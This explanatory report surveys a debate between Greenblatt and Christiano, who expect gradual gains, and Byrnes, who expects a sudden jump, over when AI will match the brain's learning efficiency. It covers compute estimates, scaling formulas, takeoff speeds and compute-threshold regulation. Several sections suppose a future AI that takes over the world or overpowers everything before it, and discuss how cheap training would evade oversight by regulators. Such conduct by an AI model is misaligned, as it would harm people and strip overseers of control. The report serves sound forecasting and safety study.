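# Will AI reach brain-level efficiency gradually or through a sudden jump?

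## Brain-level efficiency and the two predictions

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, which takes an enormous amount of computation. By many estimates, a human brain performs far less computation over two or three decades of learning than the largest AI companies now use to train a single model. Brain-level efficiency is the point at which an AI system could reach general human competence with roughly the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The brain already does this, so it is physically possible. Researchers disagree about whether AI will get there gradually or through a sudden jump.

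On the gradual view, AI algorithms already improve several-fold a year, and the remaining gap to brain-level efficiency will close through many modest improvements that developers add to mainstream models as they find them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a version of this view in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Greenblatt expects weaker versions of any new kind of AI to come first, probably in combination with LLMs. He also expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people in essentially every domain) on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster of chips will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. It would count heavily against this view if one method cut the computation behind expert-level performance a hundredfold within a few months, or if a method overtook mainstream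 models without first passing through a weaker, useful stage.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms for their bearing on AI safety, argues instead that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and that sooner or later someone will find a different one that closes most of the gap at once. Byrnes estimates that the new method will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Byrnes is wrong if LLMs reach superintelligence through accumulated improvements, or if the new method is found but then spends many years as a useful, widely sold, slowly improving product.

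A sudden jump need not happen soon. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the discovery was 5 to 25 years away, so several years without it would not refute the prediction. That makes it harder to test than the gradual prediction, which can be checked against each year's new models.

### Compute, loss and multipliers

This report measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or a brain computes.

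Training an LLM takes at least two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers reward good answers, turning the model into an assistant that can write code or solve science problems. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. To compute it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

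Companies care about this number because it changes so predictably. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding AI's overall advance. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but that it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage.

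A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose a training method reaches a loss of 2.0 with 10^24 FLOP and 1.9 with 10^25 FLOP. A researcher then changes the algorithm, and the new method reaches 1.9 with 2×10^24 FLOP. The new method has a compute multiplier of 5 because it needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same loss. If the multiplier holds at larger scales, a company that still uses 10^25 FLOP now gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 5×10^25. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, calls that larger figure effective compute. The new method has higher algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it needs less training compute to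 reach a fixed level of performance. Better training data can also produce a compute multiplier without any change to the algorithm.

Independent efficiency improvements multiply, so ten improvements of 2x each give the same total gain (2^10, or 1,024x) as a single 1,024x discovery. Much of the dispute is about whether to expect many small improvements or one large one.

The multiplier may also depend on the size of the training run. Method B might be worth 5x at 10^25 FLOP and 20x at 10^27, because its loss falls more steeply with compute. Epoch AI calls such a change scale-dependent, and cites the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Scale-dependent improvements complicate the dispute because a single discovery can look minor in the small experiments where researchers first try it, then yield growing gains for years as companies do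 larger training runs. Someone who looked only at the yearly totals would see steady progress and might credit it to a steady stream of inventions.

### The computation in a human lifetime

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares several ways of estimating the computing power sufficient to do what the brain does. The method Carlsmith trusted most estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. At a few FLOP per signal, the total is around 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought this was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create.

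Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the rate into a total. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an intelligent person to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This total is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which puts the lifetime figure between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Byrnes's guess for a future brain-like algorithm is near the bottom of that range.

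GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run on public record, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Companies now rarely disclose these figures. But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a frontier run in 2026 plausibly used 1–3×10^27 FLOP.

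| Learner | Total computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| Human, birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 500 |
| Frontier run of 2026, from the trend | 1–3×10^27 | 1,000–3,000 |

The table compares compute budgets that produce different abilities, so its last line doesn't show that AI is a thousand or more times less efficient than the brain. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Hardly any human upbringing, whether it takes 10^24 FLOP or some other amount, produces someone who could match the mathematics score, and the same model also writes software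 and handles professional work across many fields. The brain may not be more efficient at all for skills like these.

Other work points the other way. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence, and Byrnes observed in 2025 that AI systems were nowhere near doing so. If no model can do a task, nobody knows how much training compute it would require, so the ratio to the brain's compute can't be calculated. Greenblatt handles this by setting a demanding target, the performance of top human experts. In Greenblatt's usage, an AI "1000x less compute efficient than the human brain" needs a thousand lifetimes of computation to match those experts, while already outdoing them at a number of specific tasks. By that definition, if a 2026 model still trails experts in part of their work, the gap for that part is wider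 than its training compute suggests.

Cotra doubted that the lifetime figure was a good guide to how much computation AI would need. Evolution gives babies a head start, perhaps including an intuitive grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language, and the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out the computation that produced it. Cotra's rough estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 10^41 FLOP. Artefacts also tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. Even if the lifetime figure was the right anchor, Cotra's median guess for AI built with 2020 methods was about a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Frontier training runs have now reached roughly that size.

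AI might keep becoming more efficient after it matches the brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the same 10^24 FLOP and roughly estimates that training could become 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning, since people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study and brains face biological constraints that computers don't.

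### Training, data and running costs

People comparing AI with the brain tend to confuse three kinds of efficiency: the compute needed for training, the data needed for training, and the resources needed to run a finished model. An algorithm can improve any one of these without improving the others.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. A system can use little training compute and still need a lot of data. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used about a tenth of the computation in the lifetime estimate, but by Cotra's calculation it went through 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. A learner can also use extra computation to reduce the data it needs, for example by going over the same page many times. So although LLMs train on far more text than any person reads, a discovery that closed this gap would not necessarily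 reduce training compute by a similar factor.

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The price of running models also falls independently of training costs. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 9x to 900x per year, depending on the level. Part of any such drop can come from cheaper hardware or smaller models, and these price drops don't measure progress in how efficiently AI learns.

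Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can lead to a similar mistake. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT using 3% of BERT's training compute. That looks like a multiplier of more than 30, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist first. Distillation is mainly a source of catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed for a level of performance that AI has already reached. Frontier progress raises the best performance available, which even a thousandfold drop in the compute needed for last year's best model would not do by itself.

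### What "sudden" can mean

People who argue about a sudden jump may have in mind a jump in efficiency, a jump in capability, or a short warning.

A jump in efficiency is a steep one-off fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It counts as a discontinuity if it is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, so the classification depends on that rate as well as the size of the jump. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of around 10x a year for recent progress, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. A discovery worth 1,000x would equal three years of progress at 10x a year, which is a large step but hardly a discontinuity, and about ten years at 2x a year.

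A jump in capability is a steep rise in what the best systems can do, and it can happen with no change in pretraining efficiency. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that capability scores at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier. An efficiency jump produces a capability jump only if someone has the chips to exploit it and the new method keeps improving at larger scale. This is why there is interest in compute overhang, which is installed computing power that a better algorithm could use at once to gain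 much more capability. With a large enough overhang, a discovery made on a few chips could be scaled up without first building a data centre.

A short warning means that little calendar time passes between outsiders first taking a method seriously and the method producing superhuman systems. Byrnes's zero to two years refers to this interval. A thousandfold efficiency gain would surprise few people if it came from a line of research that the whole field had followed for a decade. If a company made the same gain in secret through thirty small steps, it would look abrupt to everyone outside.

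A longer warning would give people more time to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. If Greenblatt is right, developers and governments will be able to study AI that automates large parts of research while it still needs giant clusters. Byrnes expects no such period, and concludes that safety work on the new kind of AI has to happen while that AI is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations.

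The disagreement also affects policies that track large data centres or large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI has compiled a list of models above that threshold. A system trained with brain-level efficiency would use 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Under the gradual prediction, this problem is manageable because the first systems at any new level come from the biggest clusters and regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known and developed, and thinks that knowing where the giant data centres are would help only marginally.

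Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss would deal with some of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argues that loss is a better yardstick than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency. A limit on loss would apply to a more efficient LLM however few chips were used to train it. But it might miss the system Byrnes has in mind, which would not learn by imitating human text and so might have no comparable loss.

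## The argument that efficiency will arrive in steps

The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress in 2008, before today's language models existed, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI to leap to superintelligence. The rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it is known in the field as "takeoff". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of how the dispute continued, treats Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor. Christiano works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, and in 2021 he defended them against Yudkowsky in a long written exchange.

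Christiano wrote mainly about how useful AI would become and what it would do to the economy. In the 2025 reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to efficiency, and to an algorithm quite unlike an LLM. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Before anyone has the finished version of a new kind of AI, someone will have a weaker version that is already useful.
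2. Developers can combine the weaker version with language models, so it adds to the existing trend.
3. The new method first reaches a high level of ability at great expense, on a large cluster of chips.
4. Getting from there to the brain's efficiency takes years of further work on the algorithm.

If all four are true, nobody will go straight from an obscure method to superintelligence on a few chips, because others will have built powerful but expensive versions first. The argument doesn't depend on LLMs being the final design. Greenblatt estimated about a 65% chance that LLMs would be the main route to AI that fully automates AI research, assuming such AI arrives before 2035, but only perhaps a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling up LLMs.

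### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that somebody will usually pay for it. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

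Yudkowsky agreed that a precursor would exist but denied that it had to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it was useless as a power source. Two nearly identical reactors can behave very differently, because the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.1% smaller than the last and keeps growing if each is 0.1% larger. Similarly, an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not be 95% as useful as one built on all 20. The argument for gradual progress therefore needs a stronger premise, that the weaker version will be useful in its own right and will come years before the finished one.

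Christiano's answer depends on how much money is invested in the field. A newcomer can make a large jump cheaply in a field where few people have worked, because nobody has taken the easy gains, but the leading projects have already taken them in a field where companies spend billions. Christiano expected AI to become the second kind of field, with investment eventually in the trillions of dollars. He said the two views would move closer together if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

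The boom in AI investment since then is some evidence for Christiano's view. Greenblatt treats it as a 2:1 update, meaning that the boom was about twice as likely if takeoff is slow and continuous as if it is sudden. Someone who started at even odds would move to 67% for the gradual view. Someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff would still be 82% sure.

Investment has gone mostly into LLMs, though, so Christiano's reasoning is weaker for the rest of AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the decisive method might come from a neglected part of the field, where one company could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to come from researchers in such an area experimenting with toy models. To rule out a sudden jump of this kind, a gradualist has to assume that investors will spot a promising result early and act on it.

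Greenblatt also disputes the idea that a simple algorithm must be quick to develop. Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that once people find it, little work will remain. Greenblatt replies that much of a modern LLM also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, yet getting from the basic ideas to today's systems took many years of research.

History also gives Christiano some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for a large discontinuity near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. It finds no argument that justifies odds above the base rate for all technologies, which it calls extremely low, but it leaves the question open. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare when there is a lot of money to be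 made.

### Combining the new method with language models

LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text. Byrnes argues that brains learn differently, so a brain-like algorithm would have to develop human-level understanding from scratch and would look unimpressive for most of that process.

Greenblatt thinks developers would find a way around this. Nearly every approach to AI lets them combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Even if people learn little by imitation, Greenblatt expects that a modified brain-like algorithm would do better after 10^26 FLOP of imitation learning on the best available data. Developers would want results early, so they would use the hybrid as soon as it worked at all. The new method would therefore first appear as an improvement to existing products.

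Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. Byrnes thinks it would hinder her learning if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever she was in the same situation. By the same reasoning, a hybrid would be no better than an LLM and probably worse, so it would attract no attention in a world that already has LLMs.

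But Greenblatt pointed out that LLMs do more than repeat. Training on random collections of computer code makes them better in many other contexts. People also learn a great deal from other people's behaviour, whatever the process is called, and with much less data. Greenblatt argued that the brain's algorithm need not be able to use a library of human text directly, as long as developers can find some way to exploit the text.

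Nobody can run the experiment without the new algorithm, which doesn't exist yet. Still, a single working combination would be enough to make Greenblatt right and Byrnes wrong, as long as it beat ordinary LLMs by enough for people to notice. A smaller improvement would give no warning.

In an admittedly imperfect comparison, Byrnes also likened LLMs to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that overtook them. Greenblatt observed that this suggests a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and then the new method would pass the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing power.

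### How long the gap takes to close

Greenblatt expects any new method to become viable first at massive scale. If a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, a method a thousand times less efficient than the brain needs 10^27, about as much as a frontier training run in 2026. A commenter in the same thread put the price of 3×10^23 FLOP at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, 10^27 FLOP costs about $670 million, which few organisations can pay, while 10^24 FLOP costs about $670,000, which many thousands can.

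Greenblatt notes that this order of events depends on whether people find it easier to scale the method up or to make it more efficient. Byrnes thinks researchers will do much of the efficiency work early, while the method still seems irrelevant, because few people would wait a year for a training run when a few months of programming could shorten it.

Byrnes also challenged gradualists to name the bottleneck that would keep a promising method short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and couldn't see what it would be. Greenblatt's answer is inefficiency. Moving from 1000x less efficient than the brain to parity "will take a while", and until then progress is limited by how quickly companies can assemble more chips or, more slowly, manufacture them.

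A short calculation turns "a while" into a number of years. Let G be the gap, so that G = 1,000 for an AI that needs a thousand times the brain's computation. Let r be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. After t years the total improvement is r multiplied by itself t times, or r^t, and the gap closes when that equals G:

r^t = G

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(r) = ln(G), so

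t = ln(G) / ln(r)

If efficiency improves 3x a year, closing a 1,000x gap takes ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 6.91 / 1.10, or about 6.3 years. Published estimates of the yearly rate vary widely, so the table uses four values.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to close a 10x gap | Years to close a 1,000x gap | Years to close a 100,000x gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 8.8 | 26 | 44 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
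| 4x | 1.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The three gaps reflect uncertainty about the brain's compute. Judged by training compute alone, a run of 10^27 FLOP is 10 times the top of the range for the brain's lifetime compute derived from Carlsmith's figures, and 100,000 times the bottom. The wait depends more on the rate of improvement than on the gap. Widening the gap from 1,000x to 100,000x lengthens the wait by two thirds, while slowing the rate from 3x to 1.3x a year makes it about four times as long.

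The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement, but the rate could easily rise or fall. Suppose efficiency starts out improving 3x a year. At that rate, developers would close half of a 1,000x gap on a logarithmic scale, a gain of about 32x, in 3.1 years. If AI systems then take over much of the research and the rate rises to 10x a year, the other half takes 1.5 years, for a total of 4.6. If the easy ideas run out and the rate drops to 1.3x, the other half takes 13 years. Greenblatt has in mind the case of AI speeding up research, and considers a quick jump to the brain's efficiency especially unlikely before AI can automate AI research.

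It also assumes that there is no ceiling. If LLMs can become only another 50x more efficient, improving them will never close a 1,000x gap, even if the yearly gains are large until then. Forethought estimates that the physical limits are far beyond human learning, but those limits apply to any possible algorithm, so they don't show how far LLMs can improve.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the yearly rate measures the right thing. Researchers usually calculate it from LLMs' loss or test scores, whereas Greenblatt's gap concerns matching top human experts. Improving loss or test scores might do little to close that gap if experts rely on some ability that better text prediction doesn't supply. A rate measured on LLMs also may not apply to a different algorithm. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argued that the long series of LLM improvements, to the extent that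 it is real, comes from features that a brain-like system wouldn't share, such as LLMs' reliance on data and compute.

The same formula gives the time a single large discovery would save. A discovery that multiplies efficiency by J saves ln(J)/ln(r) years, so a 10x discovery saves about two years if efficiency otherwise grows 3x a year, and nearly nine if it grows 1.3x a year.

Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400x in effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He puts the chance at about 20% for any point before extreme superintelligence. An advance of 400x would cut a 1,000x gap to 2.5x, and closing the rest at 3x a year would take ten months. Greenblatt gives a much lower chance, around 3%, to an extreme scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent,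 takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

### The argument from evolution

A commenter in the same thread offered a separate reason to expect steps. Evolution works by local search, making small changes to what already exists and keeping those that help an animal leave descendants. It can't assemble twenty parts that are useless until the last one is in place. So if the brain's algorithm consists of many innovations, each should have been useful when it appeared, and people who rediscover some of them should have something useful before they find the rest.

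The commenter made up the number twenty, but thought the genome had ample room for that many innovations. An AI with only some of them might be general but extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker. Working out the rest could take many years.

The same commenter saw a weakness in this argument, since every step may have been slightly useful while one innovation produced most of the total value. Another reply pointed out that researchers needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. The steam engine developed from simpler machines, each of which did some work. But someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is in. People who learn from neuroscience are also copying a finished machine, so the part they understand last could be the one everything else depends on.

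It's also possible that rat brains contain all the fundamental ideas behind human intelligence. If so, evolution may have taken a long time to get from rats to humans because a bigger brain also needs more blood vessels and better protection against cancer. A programmer can enlarge an AI model without solving such problems, by changing one number and buying more chips.

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but thinks observers would see little of the bad stage, because a system missing an essential part would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would count it as an important advance. Byrnes also doubts that developers could add the brain's parts to LLMs one at a time. Byrnes thinks the vital part is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that AI companies already know about the other parts that would help, such as learning from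 feedback.

This reply reveals a gap in the argument. A mutation was useful to an early mammal if it helped the animal find food, but the corresponding discovery is useful to a company only if it improves on existing products, and LLMs have made that much harder. Because evolution searches locally, the genetic changes were small and individually beneficial, but it doesn't follow that each corresponding discovery would be worth selling.

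Small genetic changes can also have large effects. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build reactors and spacecraft. Yudkowsky argues from this that a modest change in design can produce a huge rise in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, so the ability to build technology could rise abruptly as a side effect. He argued that AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so they should find a useful change sooner, while AI systems are still weak.

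*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, from an earlier round of this debate, sets out the disagreement. Simple changes of this kind must have existed, or humans could hardly have evolved. It remains uncertain whether AI developers, who are looking for simple and powerful changes, would overlook one for long. Byrnes thinks they are overlooking one now, and cites the cortex as evidence, since nobody yet understands how it learns.

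### Why gradual progress can be fast and dangerous

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expects. Christiano defines it as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano thinks AI would disrupt the world sooner in the gradual scenario, because the disruption would start with weaker systems.

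Much of the speed comes from AI's contribution to its own development. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes coding assistants that speed up research a little, later systems that help more, and near-human systems that do most of the work, so that each stage takes less time than the last. Christiano expects this to begin at an ordinary pace. If AI's share of the work starts small and grows, total progress will be only about twice the human rate when the two shares are equal, so AI doesn't overtake people by suddenly becoming thousands of times faster. But the pace can rise quickly after that. If one doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months, the next 6 and the next 3, and the pattern continues, any number of doublings will fit into 24 months. Some practical limit would end the process, but the acceleration would not involve a single great discovery.

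The move from skilled human to superhuman performance could be quick as well. Greenblatt estimates that ten times more effective compute currently raises an LLM's performance by roughly one standard deviation of human ability, and expects about 1.2 near the level of top experts. At 1.2, a rise of five standard deviations, enough to take an average performer past nearly everyone alive, requires about 15,000x more effective compute. That would take 3.2 years at Greenblatt's estimated rate of overall progress, 400x every two years. But Greenblatt can also imagine each tenfold increase bringing four to six standard deviations, as might happen if a human brain were made ten times larger. At five, the same rise would take nine months. Greenblatt forecasts a takeoff lasting six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

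Whether gradual progress would be safer is a separate dispute. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it would be, even if AGI comes soon. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* accepts that studying weaker systems first would help, but gives a reason for doubt based on a few cases, such as the first atomic bomb and the particle colliders at CERN. When a project has to cross one obvious threshold, its critics know what to object to, and a clear argument might stop it. If abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without weighing the danger. Byrnes is more pessimistic and thinks that even if the rise to superintelligence were divided into three or five stages, at least one would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

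Steady progress also spreads the technology. If efficiency improves 4x a year, the cost would fall from $670 million to $670,000 in five years, or sooner if chips also get cheaper. Even without a sudden jump in any single year, a government that began by supervising a handful of companies would then face thousands of possible developers.

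## The argument that one discovery could close the gap

Unlike Christiano and Greenblatt, who reason from how technologies usually improve, Byrnes reasons from the brain. People can found companies and develop new sciences, so some algorithm can do these things, and Byrnes thinks LLMs don't have it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he also claims that the missing algorithm is fairly simple, that it needs very little computation to train, and that once a version of it does anything impressive, almost no work remains before superintelligence. The algorithm could exist even if all of these claims were false. If it took a lot of computation to train or a long time to perfect, it would arrive much as Greenblatt expects.

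### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. On this account, the whole cortex starts out more or less random and learns vision, language, movement and abstract reasoning by the same procedure. Nobody knows what that procedure is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes infers that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be found, since anyone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does what the cortex does.

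A commenter objected that even a correct simulation might look useless at first, because a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of upbringing before it reasons well, and nobody has given the toy models anything similar. Byrnes softened the wording but thought a suitable upbringing would be easy to provide, perhaps with existing simulated environments and free internet access. Byrnes also pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy.

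It's also possible that the cortex runs an algorithm AI researchers already have. Another commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning and who wrote that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brains can't use the standard method for training neural networks in its usual form, so a familiar algorithm might be hard to recognise in living tissue. Someone who had modelled the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack counterparts to the deeper structures. If so, developers could add the missing parts to an LLM, which would favour the gradual view.

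The record of rival designs also seems to count against Byrnes, but it covers only models trained to predict text. RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM process text quite differently from the transformer, yet they match it without substantially beating it. The commenter who raised this concluded that most gains come from scale, while a reply noted that the bottleneck might lie in the overall approach these models share. The comparison is good evidence that replacing one text predictor with another won't yield a huge gain, but much weaker evidence about an algorithm that learns in some other way.

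### What LLMs are supposed to lack

Byrnes stated in 2025, without arguing for it, that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, but later gave more specific explanations. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes dropped the word "plateau" because chess engines haven't plateaued either and can still only play chess. Byrnes also admitted being somewhat surprised by how much LLMs could do.

In the interview, Byrnes imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a data centre with a virtual world to explore. He doubts they would produce anything like the language, science and world economy that millions of people developed over thousands of years on a planet with no outside help. An LLM holds new ideas in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can use at one time, while most of its knowledge is in the internal numbers set during training. Byrnes thinks people can keep building new concepts on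 top of earlier ones because their brains keep changing as they learn.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning (RL) has had nothing like the effect on LLMs that it had on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero overtook centuries of human knowledge of those games in training runs of 72 hours. In Byrnes's account, LLMs take in human knowledge by imitation, and reinforcement learning then adjusts how they use it. Byrnes says that mathematicians who study a recent AI proof can usually understand it with concepts they already have or can find in a textbook.

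This claim is hard to test. Byrnes still thinks there is a kind of "figuring things out" that LLMs will never manage, but finds it tricky to say which real tasks that rules out. LLMs have already produced new mathematical results, such as one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes regards such results as small steps beyond existing knowledge, but it isn't clear how large a step would count against the claim.

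LLMs that can produce new mathematics might also help find the next learning algorithm. Byrnes expects them to help only as programming libraries and search engines do, and says that more help wouldn't matter much because the danger begins after the discovery. But their help does affect whether the discovery would count as a discontinuity. If LLMs can do much of the research, ordinary progress will probably be fast by the time the new algorithm is found, so a jump of any given size will equal fewer years of progress at that rate.

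### How simple the algorithm could be

Byrnes's argument for simplicity begins with the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which a computer could store in 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A list of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses, at one bit each, would take at least 12.5 million megabytes. The genome can't contain a wiring plan of that size, so it must contain instructions for growing a brain that learns most of what it knows. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

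A short description can still be hard to work out. One commenter pointed out that evolution may have packed the genome's information very tightly, so we shouldn't think of it as an elegant computer program, and it might hold more separate ideas than its length suggests. Byrnes replied that researchers needn't decode all of it, because an AI can do without some of the brain's instructions, such as those that specify which muscles to contract to vomit. Byrnes also considers the uniformity of the cortex better evidence of simplicity than the size of the genome.

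Greenblatt's objection, that LLMs also have a simple core and still took years of research, is harder to answer. Byrnes addressed it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which contrasts two views of how machine learning improves. On the first view, people working on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. On the second, a great many improvements are possible, and they take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view, and thinks the history of LLMs supports it once one separates better algorithms from better data and other sources of progress.

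Byrnes doesn't regard the comparison with LLMs as strong evidence either way, but gives two reasons why a brain-like algorithm should mature faster than LLMs did. First, it wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities, so researchers wouldn't need to spend years improving the data. Second, it would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas quickly. The second reason depends on Byrnes's estimate of the compute.

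### Training on a gaming graphics card

Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics card, both to run and to train from scratch. Byrnes also estimates that training will take 1,000 times less compute than LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, so the new algorithm would take about 2×10^22. Training on a single card might take many months, but Byrnes expects that researchers would use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. This roughly matches the 2×10^22 figure, since ten H100s at full speed perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.2×10^22 FLOP in two weeks.

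This claim goes beyond brain-level efficiency, because the central estimate for a human lifetime is 10^24 FLOP, 50 times Byrnes's figure. An algorithm that needed 10^24 FLOP would keep ten H100s busy for more than three years, or about 800 of them for two weeks. Many companies could afford 800 chips, but a few researchers in a basement could not.

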